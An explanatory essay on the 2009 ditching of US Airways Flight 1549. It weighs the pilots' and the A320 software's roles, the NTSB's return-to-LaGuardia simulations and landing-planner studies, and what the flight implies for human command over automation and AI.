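# The "Miracle on the Hudson" and the debate over human judgment and automation

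## What did the pilots do on Flight 1549, and what did the computers do?

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese less than two minutes after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport for Charlotte, North Carolina, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew made a deliberate emergency landing on the Hudson River, known as a ditching, and all 155 people aboard survived. The event became famous as the "Miracle on the Hudson", and many people have since cited it as proof that skilled humans must stay in command of automated systems. Some extend the lesson to AI. But the airplane was heavily computerized, so the lesson depends on what the pilots did and what the software did.

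The fullest account is *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation of the accident. It combines the cockpit voice recording, the flight data and interviews with both pilots.

### The crew and the airplane

The captain, Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger, was 57, a former Air Force fighter pilot with 19,663 flying hours, 4,765 of them in this type of airplane. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, was 49 and had 15,643 hours, but only 37 in this type, which he had qualified to fly two weeks earlier. The two had first flown together that week.

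The airplane was an Airbus A320, which has fly-by-wire controls. When the pilot moves a small sidestick, computers read the movement and send electrical signals to the hydraulic actuators that pitch and roll the airplane. Because the pilot's commands pass through software, Airbus could program in limits, known as flight envelope protection.

The most important limit here is alpha protection, which limits the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and lift drops sharply. This is called a stall. Once the angle passes a set threshold, the A320's computers start treating the stick's position as a command for a particular angle of attack, and even pulling the stick fully back cannot command more than the permitted maximum. This protection works only in "normal law", the standard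 mode of the flight controls, and computer or power failures can put the airplane into other modes.

None of this is an autopilot. Sullenberger flew the glide by hand, through the computers.

### From the geese to the river

Skiles was flying the climb when Sullenberger said "birds" at 15:27:10. Thumps followed a second later, at about 2,800 feet and 4.5 miles from LaGuardia. Each engine sucked in at least two geese weighing about eight pounds apiece. Fan speed fell from 82 percent to 35 percent in the left engine and to 15 percent in the right.

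Sullenberger switched on the engine ignition, then started the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines do not. At 15:27:23, twelve seconds after the strike, he took the controls. Five seconds later, he asked Skiles for the dual-engine failure checklist. The airplane coasted up to about 3,060 feet, then began to descend.

Sullenberger first told the controller that they were turning back toward LaGuardia. When the controller offered a runway there, he answered at 15:28:11 that they were "unable" and might end up in the Hudson. He asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and agreed to try it. At 15:29:11 he told the cabin to brace for impact, and at 15:29:25 he ruled out Teterboro too.

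At 15:29:45 Sullenberger called for flaps, the panels that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed. As they came out, the airplane sank to about 210 feet, rose briefly to about 360 feet and sank again. He asked Skiles whether he had any ideas, and Skiles replied, "actually not." From about 100 feet Sullenberger pulled the stick back to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. The stick reached its rear stop at 15:30:41. Two seconds later the airplane hit the water at 125 knots, with its nose up 9.5 degrees and its wings nearly level.

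### What the crew contributed

Sullenberger started the APU early in the emergency, and of the pilots' actions this had the clearest technical benefit. Each engine drives a generator, but only while the engine's core turns at about 54 percent speed or more. The right core had dropped below 15 percent. The left was still turning at about 83 percent until 15:29:27, when Skiles shut it off to attempt a restart, and ten seconds later it had fallen to 39 percent. So for the last minute of the flight, neither engine could run its generator. The A320 also has an emergency turbine that swings out into the airstream, but the NTSB concluded that without the APU the airplane would not have stayed in normal law, the flight-control mode that provided the stall protection Sullenberger relied on at the end of the flight.

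People often describe Sullenberger's early start of the APU as instinct, but it was the eleventh step in one part of the checklist, of which the crew reached only the ninth. The New York Review of Books was wrong to say, in a January 2010 review of a book on the flight, that starting the APU was not part of the procedure. In 2014, Sullenberger gave an interview to Wachter, a professor of medicine who was writing a book about computers in hospitals. He said he remembered two items from the checklist, the ignition and the APU, and did them immediately. He used his own judgment in deciding that those two could not wait until the crew reached them in the checklist.

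The pilots split the work. Sullenberger flew, talked to the controller and looked for somewhere to land, while Skiles worked on the engines. Skiles's inexperience on the A320 helped a little, because he was fresh from training and immediately knew where to find the right checklist. The NTSB called the teamwork excellent and listed it among the reasons people survived. But Skiles told investigators that the glide had needed little teamwork because the division of work was obvious, according to VPM's *The Inquest* (2009), an excerpt from William Langewiesche's book *Fly by Wire*.

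Sullenberger also credits Skiles with calling out heights and speeds near the water so that he could time the flare. The cockpit transcript only partly supports this. It has one height call, at 250 feet, and two speed calls, the last of them 27 seconds before touchdown.

Then there was the decision to use the river at all, which the NTSB judged to have given the best chance of survival.

### What the software did in the last 150 feet

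Airbus simulated the end of the flight and found that alpha protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. This had two opposing effects.

The useful computer protection was the one that let Sullenberger pull the stick all the way back without any risk of stalling. In an airplane without it, a pilot flying that slowly has to judge for himself how close the airplane is to stalling, and if it stalls at 50 feet, it falls the rest of the way.

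The airplane's angle-of-attack protection mode also has features that can weaken a pilot's nose-up commands, and they did so below 100 feet. The airplane touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, while the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5. The pilot could not use the remaining margin of about 3.5 degrees, even with the stick all the way back. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, states that the protection "inhibited the flare". Airbus's training did not cover this behavior, and the NTSB recommended that pilots learn about it.

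Sullenberger told Wachter that "no airlines knew about" the feature and that because of it "we hit a little bit harder". His account seems fair, including the "little bit". The NTSB's findings give no figure for how much softer the landing would otherwise have been, and the investigators also wrote that the airplane delivered the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time.

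### Warnings, engines and the checklist

The computers gave the crew a lot of information, much of it useless. The crew got a wind warning to go around, which means to climb away and try again, but the airplane had no thrust to climb. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are descending toward terrain, produced 15 alerts in the last minute and a half, when the crew already knew they were descending.

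The NTSB thought those ground alerts had probably also suppressed the A320's spoken low-speed warning, which never sounded. Airbus had ranked that warning below the ground alerts, so a ground alert silences it. A separate ditching checklist tells pilots to switch the ground alerts off. Airbus left out that step when it copied the ditching steps into the dual-engine checklist in 2005, although this crew never got far enough to use it. It is hard to say how much a speed warning would have helped. The prescribed response is to add thrust, but Sullenberger had none to add and could only have lowered the nose at a height of 300 feet or less.

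A more basic gap was the lack of any cockpit indication that the engines were too damaged to recover. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight them, but relighting only restores combustion, which had never stopped. The geese had broken parts inside the engine cores, and the crew could not repair them in flight. The NTSB found that a system able to identify such damage would have freed the crew for other tasks. No commercial engine had one. The US Navy and NASA had both sponsored work on the idea, but funding for both efforts ran out.

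The checklist made matters worse. Airbus had reasonably written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time, and had not considered a low-altitude version. It was three pages long and called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the airplane never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part and none in the second or third. The ditching instructions were in the third part. The crew's simulator training did not cover low-altitude failures either. The exercise began at 25,000 feet and ended when one engine restarted.

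### The airspeed problem

Sullenberger also made an error, or at least flew more slowly than he intended. The best gliding speed was about 223 knots, but the flight data show that he flew at 185 to 193 knots for much of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest selectable speed, a figure the computers display to mark a safe margin above the stall. He told investigators, however, that he had held the best gliding speed until the flaps came out and had then stayed safely above the lowest selectable speed.

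This matters because a pilot without engine thrust needs speed to generate the extra lift that slows the descent in the flare, just before touchdown, and Sullenberger had little speed left. The airplane hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, while Airbus had assumed 3.5 feet per second when it certified the A320 for ditching. The rear fuselage gave way, water poured in, and the rear slide-rafts became unusable. A beam also came up through the floor and injured a flight attendant.

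The low speed also triggered alpha protection. At the recommended speed, the angle of attack would not have reached the threshold. The software weakened Sullenberger's final pull on the sidestick only because the airplane was already slow. He may not have known how slow it was, partly because other software had silenced the low-speed warning. This sequence is difficult to sort into human and machine faults.

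The NTSB attributed the airspeed to workload, stress and "task saturation", and its simulator trials suggest that calling it a blunder is harsh. In 12 usable simulated ditchings without power, pilots aimed to meet the water at a descent angle of half a degree. Eleven came in at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 for Flight 1549, even though the simulator pilots knew what was coming and were in no danger. The only pilot who succeeded was an Airbus test pilot using a special technique.

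### Luck and ferries

People could still have died after the touchdown, because the river was about 41°F and cold shock can kill within three to five minutes. The first ferry arrived in just under four minutes. Seven commuter ferries took people off the wings and rafts, and the last rescue vessel left with survivors about 24 minutes after touchdown. It was daylight, with good visibility and calm water. The airplane also carried equipment for long overwater flights, although this route did not require it, and about 64 people used its forward slide-rafts.

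The NTSB wrote that the success of the ditching "mostly resulted from a series of fortuitous circumstances", and it counted the very experienced crew among them.

### The quarrel over credit

In *Fly by Wire* (2009), Langewiesche, a journalist and pilot, presents two heroes he thought the public had overlooked: the A320 itself and Bernard Ziegler, the Airbus engineer and pilot who championed its control system. He wrote that Ziegler "reached out across the years and cradled them all", a line quoted in Metro's *Still clinging to a ‘Hudson miracle’*. In the excerpt that VPM published, he praises Sullenberger's concentration and flying skill, but also says the computers intervened at the end "to guarantee a survivable touchdown". He reports that Airbus test pilots and engineers had been seething over Sullenberger's silence about the airplane. Pilots' unions had fought the A320's design for years,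 and Sullenberger was a committed union man.

Sullenberger answered the same month. In *Sullenberger Takes Issue With New Book*, Negroni (2009) reported for The New York Times that Sullenberger said the book "greatly overstates how much it mattered" that the airplane was automated, and that the outcome would have been the same in a more conventional Boeing. Langewiesche said he was mystified. He told Negroni that he did not think the system's role was critical, but that it was working and was part of the story. Skiles stayed out of the dispute, shrugging when the question came up at an air show, according to Phelps in *Famous Name in Aviation Literature Addresses Hudson Ditching*.

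The NTSB's findings support Sullenberger on the main point. The board listed the pilots' decisions and teamwork, the overwater equipment, the cabin crew and the nearby rescuers as things that helped people survive, but it did not list fly-by-wire. "Guarantee" is much too strong a word for software that was limiting the flare when the airplane struck the water at more than three times the planned rate of descent.

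Langewiesche still has a point, though Sullenberger's first reply dismissed it. The NTSB found that keeping the protections active improved the outcome, and they are designed for situations like Sullenberger's, when he was flying 15 knots too slow with the stick pulled all the way back. He had partly accepted this by 2014, when he told Wachter that the software "put guardrails out there" and had kept him from stalling.

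His claim about the Boeing is harder to assess. A Boeing would not have blocked his last pull, but it also would not have stopped him from pulling too far. Boeing airliners shake the control column as a stall approaches, while the A320 gives no such warning that a pilot can feel, so in a Boeing he might have noticed his speed sooner and flown a better approach. The NTSB's trials cannot settle the matter because they used only A320 simulators.

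## Could the airplane have returned to LaGuardia?

The NTSB also used Airbus's simulators to test whether the crew had needed to land in the river. The airplane could probably have reached a runway if Sullenberger had committed to one within about half a minute of the bird strike. He had no way of knowing that in time, and the margin was so small that trying would have been too risky.

### The simulator tests in Toulouse

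In April 2009, investigators spent three days at the Airbus training center in Toulouse, France, with representatives of Airbus, US Airways, the pilots' union and the French accident investigation agency. They programmed the simulators with the accident's wind, temperature and airplane weight. Each attempt to reach an airport began shortly before the engines lost thrust. The pilots had a full briefing beforehand and turned toward an airport as soon as the thrust was gone.

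They flew 20 of these runs, and the NTSB discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. Eight of the other 15 ended in a successful landing. (A runway's number is its compass heading in tens of degrees, so an airplane lands on runway 13 heading roughly southeast.)

| Runway | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |

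An immediate turn is unrealistic, because a real crew must first recognize how much thrust it has lost and choose a course. The NTSB allowed 35 seconds for this. One pilot tried to return to runway 13 after that delay and failed.

The single run with a delay is weak evidence that the delay mattered, because two of the seven runs to runway 13 failed with no delay at all. By the usual statistical convention, one failure in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95 percent. One run also can't show how long pilots could have waited and still reached the runway. The NTSB cited the run when concluding that the river gave the best chance of survival, but the other runs support that conclusion too, since pilots who knew what was coming and turned at once still missed the runway nearly half the time.

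It is hard to say whether 35 seconds was the right allowance. Sullenberger told the controller he was turning back about 22 seconds after the strike, but he took about a minute to rule LaGuardia out.

### Airbus, the headlines and the film

Airbus gave the NTSB its own assessment, which became public on 4 May 2010. Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible from an aircraft flight performance point of view" but said that the river seemed "the most appropriate decision". The airplane could have glided to the runway, but the crew would have had to choose it before they could know that it was within reach.

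The headlines mostly reported that the airplane could have returned, but not the conditions for doing so. CBS News ran its story that day under "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", and MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) said Sullenberger "could have made it back safely". Both stories also reported that Airbus supported his decision. DNAinfo (2010) explained more fully that Sullenberger would have had to decide almost instantly, with no time to weigh the risk of crashing into the neighborhoods around the airport.

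In Clint Eastwood's film *Sully* (2016), the investigators behave like prosecutors and broadcast simulator flights live into the hearing until Sullenberger, played by Tom Hanks, objects that the tests gave the pilots no time to react. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the real hearing, responded in his 2022 column *Sullying Sully?*. He wrote that the tests had taken place seven weeks before the hearing and that the NTSB's own human factors experts had proposed adding a delay for reaction time. Sullenberger answered questions at the hearing for 38 minutes. The staff had worried that the press would use the test results against him. Sumwalt's column also implies that several pilots tried the delayed return and failed, but the NTSB's report describes only one such run.

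Robert Benzon, who led the investigation, said in CBS News' *Former NTSB investigators have beef with movie "Sully"* (2016), "We're not the KGB. We're not the Gestapo." Tom Haueter, the board's former head of major accident investigations, feared that the film would discourage pilots from cooperating in future. Hanks said that Sullenberger himself had asked the filmmakers to remove the investigators' real names because they were not prosecutors. But Sullenberger also endorsed the film in a studio statement printed by FA Mag, saying that the story "came from my experiences". The film correctly shows that the delay mattered but misattributes the idea of accounting for it.

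### How much height a turn costs

An airplane without thrust loses height as it glides. Its glide ratio is the distance it travels forward for each unit of height it loses. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (Paul, Hole and colleagues, 2017) used a ratio of 17.25 to 1 for an A320 flying straight at its best gliding speed. But Flight 1549 was heading north, away from LaGuardia, so it would have had to turn around first.

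To turn, a pilot banks the airplane, which tilts the wing's lift to one side. Only the vertical part of the lift still holds the airplane up, and that part shrinks with the cosine of the bank angle. So:

glide ratio in a turn = straight glide ratio × cos(bank angle)

A steeper bank therefore makes the glide worse, but it also makes the circle smaller, since the radius of the turn is proportional to the speed squared divided by the tangent of the bank angle. The height lost in a half-circle is its length, π times the radius, divided by the glide ratio. At the 225 knots that Paul and colleagues assumed, the figures are as follows.

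| Bank angle | Glide ratio | Turn radius (feet) | Height lost in a half-circle (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 16.21 to 1 | 12,319 | about 2,390 |
| 30° | 14.92 to 1 | 7,766 | about 1,640 |
| 45° | 12.19 to 1 | 4,484 | about 1,160 |

A steeper bank worsens the glide but tightens the turn, and the tighter turn matters more, so the airplane loses less height overall. Flight 1549 peaked at about 3,060 feet, roughly five and a half miles from LaGuardia. A half-circle at 30 degrees of bank would have left it at about 1,420 feet, enough to glide another 4.6 miles and fall short of the airport. At 45 degrees it would have had about 1,900 feet left, enough to glide 6.2 miles and reach LaGuardia with little to spare. Neither figure includes a second turn to line up with the runway.

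These sums are only illustrative, because the airplane was flying at about 185 knots at its highest point. A slower airplane turns in a smaller circle, but below its best gliding speed it also glides less efficiently and has less margin above the stall. In a 45-degree bank, the wing must produce about 41 percent more lift than in straight flight, which takes a larger angle of attack or more speed. The NTSB found that later in the glide, at about the same speed, the angle of attack was 7 to 9 degrees. With the flaps up, the software limited it to 11 degrees, so Sullenberger probably could not have held a 45-degree turn at that speed without first lowering the nose and losing height to gain speed.

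### Two landing planners and one cutoff

In *Fly by Wire*, Langewiesche complained that the A320's computers had data on the airplane's height, the wind, the terrain and the nearby runways, yet gave the crew no help in choosing where to land. Engineers had been working for years on emergency landing planners, software that computes which runways a disabled airplane can reach and a path to each. *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* describes how Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, ran one on the data from Flight 1549 in 2010. Paul and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, ran another in 2017.

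The two planners work in much the same way. Each starts from the airplane's recorded position, height and heading, and calculates the shortest path to a runway, typically a turn, a straight line and a second turn. It then subtracts the height the airplane would lose on that path. The planner rejects the runway if the airplane would arrive too low, and lengthens the path if it would arrive too high. Both teams repeated this at four-second intervals along the actual flight until no runway was within reach.

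Their results look very different at first. Atkins found reachable runways at 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and none at 16. Paul and colleagues found them until 28 seconds, or until 36 with a better glide ratio. But Atkins started the clock when the airplane reached its peak altitude, and Paul and colleagues started theirs 16 seconds earlier, when Sullenberger said "birds". The coordinates of Atkins's 12-second point and their 28-second point are the same. Both planners found the last way back from the same spot in the sky, which the airplane passed at 15:27:38, about 27 seconds after the bird strike. (Atkins's abstract puts the limit at about 16 seconds after the strike, which is misleading, because the clock in the paper itself starts at the peak.)

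The teams reached this shared cutoff from quite different assumptions.

| | Atkins | Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | 35° | 20°, 30° or 45° (only 45° works at the end) |
| Speed | 160 knots | 225 knots |
| Straight glide ratio | about 15 to 1 | 17.25 to 1, or 19 to 1 |
| Height at the shared point | 2,789 feet | 3,024 feet |
| Last reachable runway | LaGuardia 22 | LaGuardia 13 |

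Paul and colleagues made more generous assumptions about the glide, the bank and the height. Their extra 235 feet adds about three quarters of a mile to a straight glide, and the NTSB's figure for the peak altitude is closer to Atkins's than to theirs. Atkins was more generous about speed, because an airplane at 160 knots turns very tightly. But the lowest selectable speed with the flaps up was about 204 knots, so an A320 could not have safely flown that glide. Atkins also left out the height the airplane could have gained or kept while slowing to 160 knots, which would have helped. The exact match is therefore partly luck, because these errors partly cancel.

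The two planners would also have directed a pilot to different runways. At the last point they share, Atkins's planner could find a path only to runway 22 and had already ruled out 13, while the planner of Paul and colleagues could find a path only to 13 and had ruled out 22.

The 19 to 1 ratio allows for some remaining thrust from the left engine, although Paul and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much there was. The flight data offer some support for the ratio. Between 15:29 and 15:30 the airplane descended from 1,200 feet to 200 at a fairly steady 185 to 193 knots, which works out to roughly 18 or 19 to 1 through the air. If 19 to 1 is right, the last chance to turn back came at 15:27:46, 35 seconds after the bird strike. The pilot in the delayed Toulouse run turned back at that same point. Because even the most favorable calculation left that pilot almost no margin, the failure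 is more credible than a single run would normally be.

### Would software have done better?

Both teams think a planner could have brought the airplane back to a runway. The best argument for this is speed. Atkins's program took less than a second on an ordinary computer. Five seconds before the earlier cutoff, Sullenberger was already turning left and telling the controller he was going back to LaGuardia. A path on his screen at that moment might have persuaded him to continue.

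A planner could also have helped by ruling runways out. From 15:28:05 onward, the controller offered three runways at LaGuardia, but by then neither planner could find a path to any of them. If both men had known at 15:27:50 that LaGuardia was out of reach, Sullenberger could have stopped discussing it and given more attention to his airspeed, which he badly needed to watch.

The software must detect the failure before it can calculate a way back, and detection takes longer than the calculation. Atkins proposed a simple trigger that activates when the throttles are set for thrust but the engines produce none. However, the left engine was still running, and its controls could not identify the damage. Paul and colleagues instead proposed measuring the glide ratio in flight. Their method needs ten seconds of steady descent, and the airplane was still coasting upward until at least 16 seconds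 after the "birds" call. The earliest measurement would therefore have come at about 26 seconds, two seconds before it became too late to return. The planner could have used a standard glide ratio until then, but the pilot would have been risking the airplane on an assumption about the damaged engines.

The pilot then has to read the plan, accept it and fly it. At a glide ratio of 17.25 to 1, every path that Paul and colleagues found from 20 seconds onward needs a 45-degree bank. Their planner uses one bank angle for all the turns on a path, so the final turn, close to the ground, is as steep as the first. They leave gentler final turns to future work. Their system penalizes steep turns at low height when it ranks paths, but this doesn't help when only one path is left. Atkins's last path has almost no straight approach before the runway, and Atkins concedes that its margin is "not great".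 Neither planner gives a probability of success that accounts for gusts or imperfect flying.

Atkins's planner had no model of terrain or water, so it could not have proposed the Hudson, or any other landing site once no runway was within reach. Paul and colleagues had no terrain model either, and they suggest adding rivers and highways as landing sites in a later version. Their planner also failed to find a path to Teterboro, although they had landed there themselves in a simulator.

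A planner good enough to advise this crew seems quite possible. It is much less certain that these two planners would have got Flight 1549 onto a runway, because that would have required a correct diagnosis, quick agreement from the pilot and nearly perfect flying, all starting within half a minute.

### Why a turn back was irrevocable

Sullenberger explained at the NTSB's hearing in June 2009 why he did not return to LaGuardia. "I had to make sure I could make it before I chose that option," he testified, and he decided he could not. He said that turning toward LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options".

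He meant that a pilot gliding along a river can land anywhere on the way down, so coming up a mile short makes no difference. But a pilot heading for a runway may discover only near the end that he is too low, when he is over houses and can't reach anywhere else to land. Sullenberger told investigators that even if he had reached the airport, he would have had to touch down neither short nor long, line up with the runway, stay on it, and descend gently enough that the landing gear did not collapse and start a fire. In his book, which CBS News quoted, he wrote that missing the runway by a few feet would have been disastrous.

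A small example shows why even a likely runway landing can be the worse bet. All of its probabilities and death tolls are invented.

- **Turn back:** There is an 80 percent chance that the airplane lands safely and nobody dies. There is a 20 percent chance that it crashes short of the runway and kills all 155 people aboard and 20 on the ground. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 175 = 35.
- **Use the river:** There is a 90 percent chance of a good ditching in which five people die, and a 10 percent chance that the airplane breaks up and 100 die. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5.

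With these numbers, landing in the river is much better, even though only turning back could save everyone, with an 80 percent chance of doing so. Turning back becomes the better choice only if the chance of reaching the runway exceeds about 92 percent. The briefed pilots in Toulouse, turning at once toward the easier of the two LaGuardia runways they tried, succeeded in five of seven attempts, or 71 percent.

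The result depends heavily on how dangerous the river is. If a ditching killed 60 people on average, turning back would be the better choice whenever its chance of success was above about 66 percent. The NTSB found that the ditching's success owed much to lucky circumstances, which suggests that the river was riskier than the outcome implies. But Sullenberger could see some of those circumstances from the cockpit, including the daylight and the calm water, and he told investigators he was confident that he could land there.

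Better information could also have changed the answer. If a planner had given the pilot good grounds to raise his estimated chance of reaching the runway from 80 to 95 percent, the expected deaths from turning back would have fallen to about nine, and he should have turned back. The planner would have had to provide an accurate estimate of how likely its path was to work.

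## Why is the flight cited for keeping skilled people in command?

Sullenberger chose a landing site that neither of the landing planners could have proposed. People who cite the flight in arguments about automation usually have something like this in mind, and their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- Designers cannot foresee every failure, so some emergencies will fall outside anything they have programmed or written a checklist for.
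- Experienced people can handle some of those emergencies.
- Therefore, experienced people should keep the authority to act and the skill to act well.

The flight fits the two premises fairly well. Neither the checklist nor the training had covered a double engine failure at such a low altitude, and the crew coped anyway. But people who can override a machine will sometimes do so wrongly. The conclusion therefore also requires that their rescues outweigh their mistakes, which one successful flight can't show.

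Flight 1549 is decent evidence that an airliner needs a human in charge, since no automated system aboard in 2009 could have picked a landing site. It is weaker evidence for keeping two pilots, as pilots' unions want. Skiles left Sullenberger free to fly by trying to restart the engines, but they could not be restarted.

Sullenberger cares most about keeping people in command who practise flying. His own career supports this, because his general flying practice prepared him for an emergency he had never practised. He told Wachter that in 42 years of flying before the Hudson landing, he had never had even one engine fail in the air.

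### Sullenberger's own position

Sullenberger argues that automation tends to give people the wrong job, though he does not oppose it. In the 2014 interview with Wachter, he said that automation had not eliminated errors, as people once hoped, but had changed their nature. It reduces the pilot's workload in cruise, when there is little to do, and can increase it when there is already too much. In between, the pilot watches the automation, and "humans are much better doers than monitors." Pilots who seldom fly by hand also lose confidence and hesitate to step in. He wanted them to fly manually more often and to have several levels of automation to choose from, so they could stay engaged without being overloaded.

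Sullenberger told Wachter there was "absolutely no way" technology could have done what he did that day. When Wachter suggested that engineers might build a mode for double engine failure, Sullenberger agreed that they could, but said it would leave out the decision about where to come down. Yet he also said the shock of the bird strike left him unable "to do the math on altitude and distance", which is a good argument for computer help, because a landing planner is meant to do that math.

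By 2017 Sullenberger was a member of the US Department of Transportation's Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation, alongside companies such as Uber, Waymo and Apple. Roy (2017) interviewed him about it in *Can Sully Transform the World of Self-Driving Cars?* Sullenberger said that if designers expect a human to step in, they must keep that person involved throughout, because someone who has only been watching will intervene late. If they take the human out, the technology must be so good that nobody ever needs to intervene, which he called "a very, very high bar". He preferred that people operate while the technology monitored them and stopped gross errors. He thought fully automatic airliners might come in the distant future, but did not think they were "the way to go".

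He also told Roy that the Airbus protections were something "we never really needed", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Wachter about the software's guardrails.

Sullenberger's congressional testimony two years later qualifies the argument. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both, false data from one angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, software that could repeatedly push the nose down without pilot input. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, yet it had assumed they would be the final safeguard if the software failed. In his *Statement of Chesley B. “Sully” Sullenberger III* (2019), he told a House subcommittee that manufacturers should not build flawed airplanes and expect pilots to compensate. He had flown recreations of both accidents in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how the crews might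 have run out of time and height.

Belief in skilled pilots can do harm if it becomes an excuse for unsafe design. Sullenberger wanted both a safer design and better pilots. He insisted that pilots practice in full simulators, because reading about an emergency on an iPad was "not even close to sufficient".

### Cars, medicine and AI

Roy, who once set a record for driving across the United States, used the interview to argue for human driving. He concluded that until fully self-driving cars arrive, a skilled driver with the best assistance technology is the safest option. Sullenberger, however, called the performance of non-professional drivers "abysmal" and their training "a national disgrace", and he favored automatic emergency braking. He also warned that roads are far messier than airways, where trained professionals follow strict procedures and keep miles apart. The argument from Flight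 1549 is about experienced people, and most motorists lack the relevant experience.

Wachter wanted to know why computers had served aviation so well and health care so poorly. Sullenberger credited aviation's habit of investigating its failures and then changing designs, procedures and training. Wachter worried that young people who grow up with automation will never acquire the older generation's skills. So medicine mostly took the flight as a lesson about practice and learning from error, and much less about who should have final authority.

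The argument applies to AI only if AI shares the weakness Sullenberger saw in cockpit technology, which he said "can only manage what has been foreseen" and programmed. That is a fair description of the A320's flight computers, but it fits modern AI less well because developers train these systems on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. A trained system will respond to situations that nobody listed, though it may respond badly.

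Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) tried to extend the point to AI in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Drawing on a 2021 article, they argued that AI lacks common sense, stops learning once its training ends, does not understand cause and effect, and cannot reason ethically. Their example was an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod because it had a label saying "iPod". Much of this is now out of date. Their argument that some situations will always fall outside the training data has held up better, but pilots also meet situations outside their training, so the relevant comparison is whether pilots or AI cope better with them.

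### Fourteen rescues

Sarter and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, also assembled some of the best evidence that crews can handle the unforeseen. They picked 14 accidents between 1988 and 2018 that had ended better than expected, mainly from an FAA database and the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union. Flight 1549 is not among them. They sorted the crews' actions into three levels. Skill-based actions are routine and need little thought, such as flying by hand in clear weather. Rule-based actions involve recognizing a known problem and applying a learned procedure. Knowledge-based actions involve working out a new solution from an understanding of the airplane.

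The interesting cases are those in which a crew changed a procedure or had none to follow.

| Flight | What went wrong | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| United 232 (1989) | Lost all hydraulic power to the flight controls | Steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines |
| Scandinavian 751 (1991) | Ice stopped both engines | Used trees to slow the descent before landing |
| British Airways 38 (2008) | Lost thrust on final approach | Partly retracted the flaps to glide over an antenna array |
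| Qantas 32 (2010) | Engine fragments damaged the wing and fuel system | Stopped transferring fuel between the wings |
| Air France 066 (2017) | An engine broke apart | Descended below the computer's recommended altitude, which ignored the extra drag |

United 232 best fits the argument for keeping skilled people in command. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had all thought the failure so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it, yet 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. Sullenberger told Wachter that he thought of that flight while talking to the controller about the Hudson. When United 232 was cleared to land on any runway, its captain, Al Haynes, joked that the controller was being "particular" in wanting a runway.

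These cases show that crews sometimes save airplanes in ways that no designer planned. Sarter and colleagues chose accidents with good outcomes, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They also deliberately left out the crews' errors, including one by the crew of Aloha Airlines 243, whom the NTSB faulted for descending too fast in a badly damaged airplane.

Those who argue for keeping skilled pilots in command also cite a finding by American Airlines' safety department that crews have to adapt standard procedure on 42 percent of flights, for reasons such as weather, air traffic control or a mechanical problem. This shows that written procedures are incomplete, but changing course around a thunderstorm is much less demanding than landing on a river, and software might well handle some of these adaptations. BALPA, the British pilots' union, cites a NASA estimate that pilots intervene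 about 157,000 times to keep flights safe for every pilot error that contributes to an accident. It also gives the accident rate as one per 810,000 flights. Assuming one pilot error per accident, that works out to roughly one intervention for every five flights. Most of these interventions must be fairly minor, since nobody thinks a fifth of all flights would crash without them.

### How experts decide quickly

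Sarter and colleagues use the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making to explain why good crews are fast. An expert compares the situation with typical ones from memory. If one matches, a workable action comes to mind, and the expert takes it, perhaps with adjustments, without listing options. If nothing matches, the expert has to build a plan and test it mentally, which is slower. Experience gives the expert more situations to compare with and makes a mismatch easier to notice early.

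This fits Sullenberger's description of the flight. He applied his general approach to any emergency, which was to fly the airplane first and then pick the best place to land, and he called the process "very intuitive".

If Klein is right, pilots clearly need practice, because a pilot who mostly watches an autopilot will learn to recognize fewer patterns. But pattern recognition is a weak reason for thinking that only humans can do the job. Machine learning also recognizes patterns from past cases, and a simulator can generate more double engine failures in a day than all pilots meet in their careers. Sarter and colleagues accept that machines can share rule-based work, and expect humans to remain necessary mainly for knowledge-based work, when no stored pattern fits.

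### The campaign for two pilots

The argument has had the most practical effect in the dispute over proposals for single-pilot operations, in which an airliner would have one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. Fortune (2022) reported that more than 40 countries had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, to help make such flights safe. In June 2023 the pilots' unions began a joint campaign against single-pilot operations, "Safety Starts with 2".

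The unions make the same argument about unforeseen emergencies, but they don't always cite the Hudson landing. Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, gives ALPA's account of the campaign without mentioning Flight 1549. According to AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, cited a near-collision at Austin, Texas, which he said two pilots had averted together. That is probably the better example for a campaign about the second pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, told ICAO's assembly that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one.

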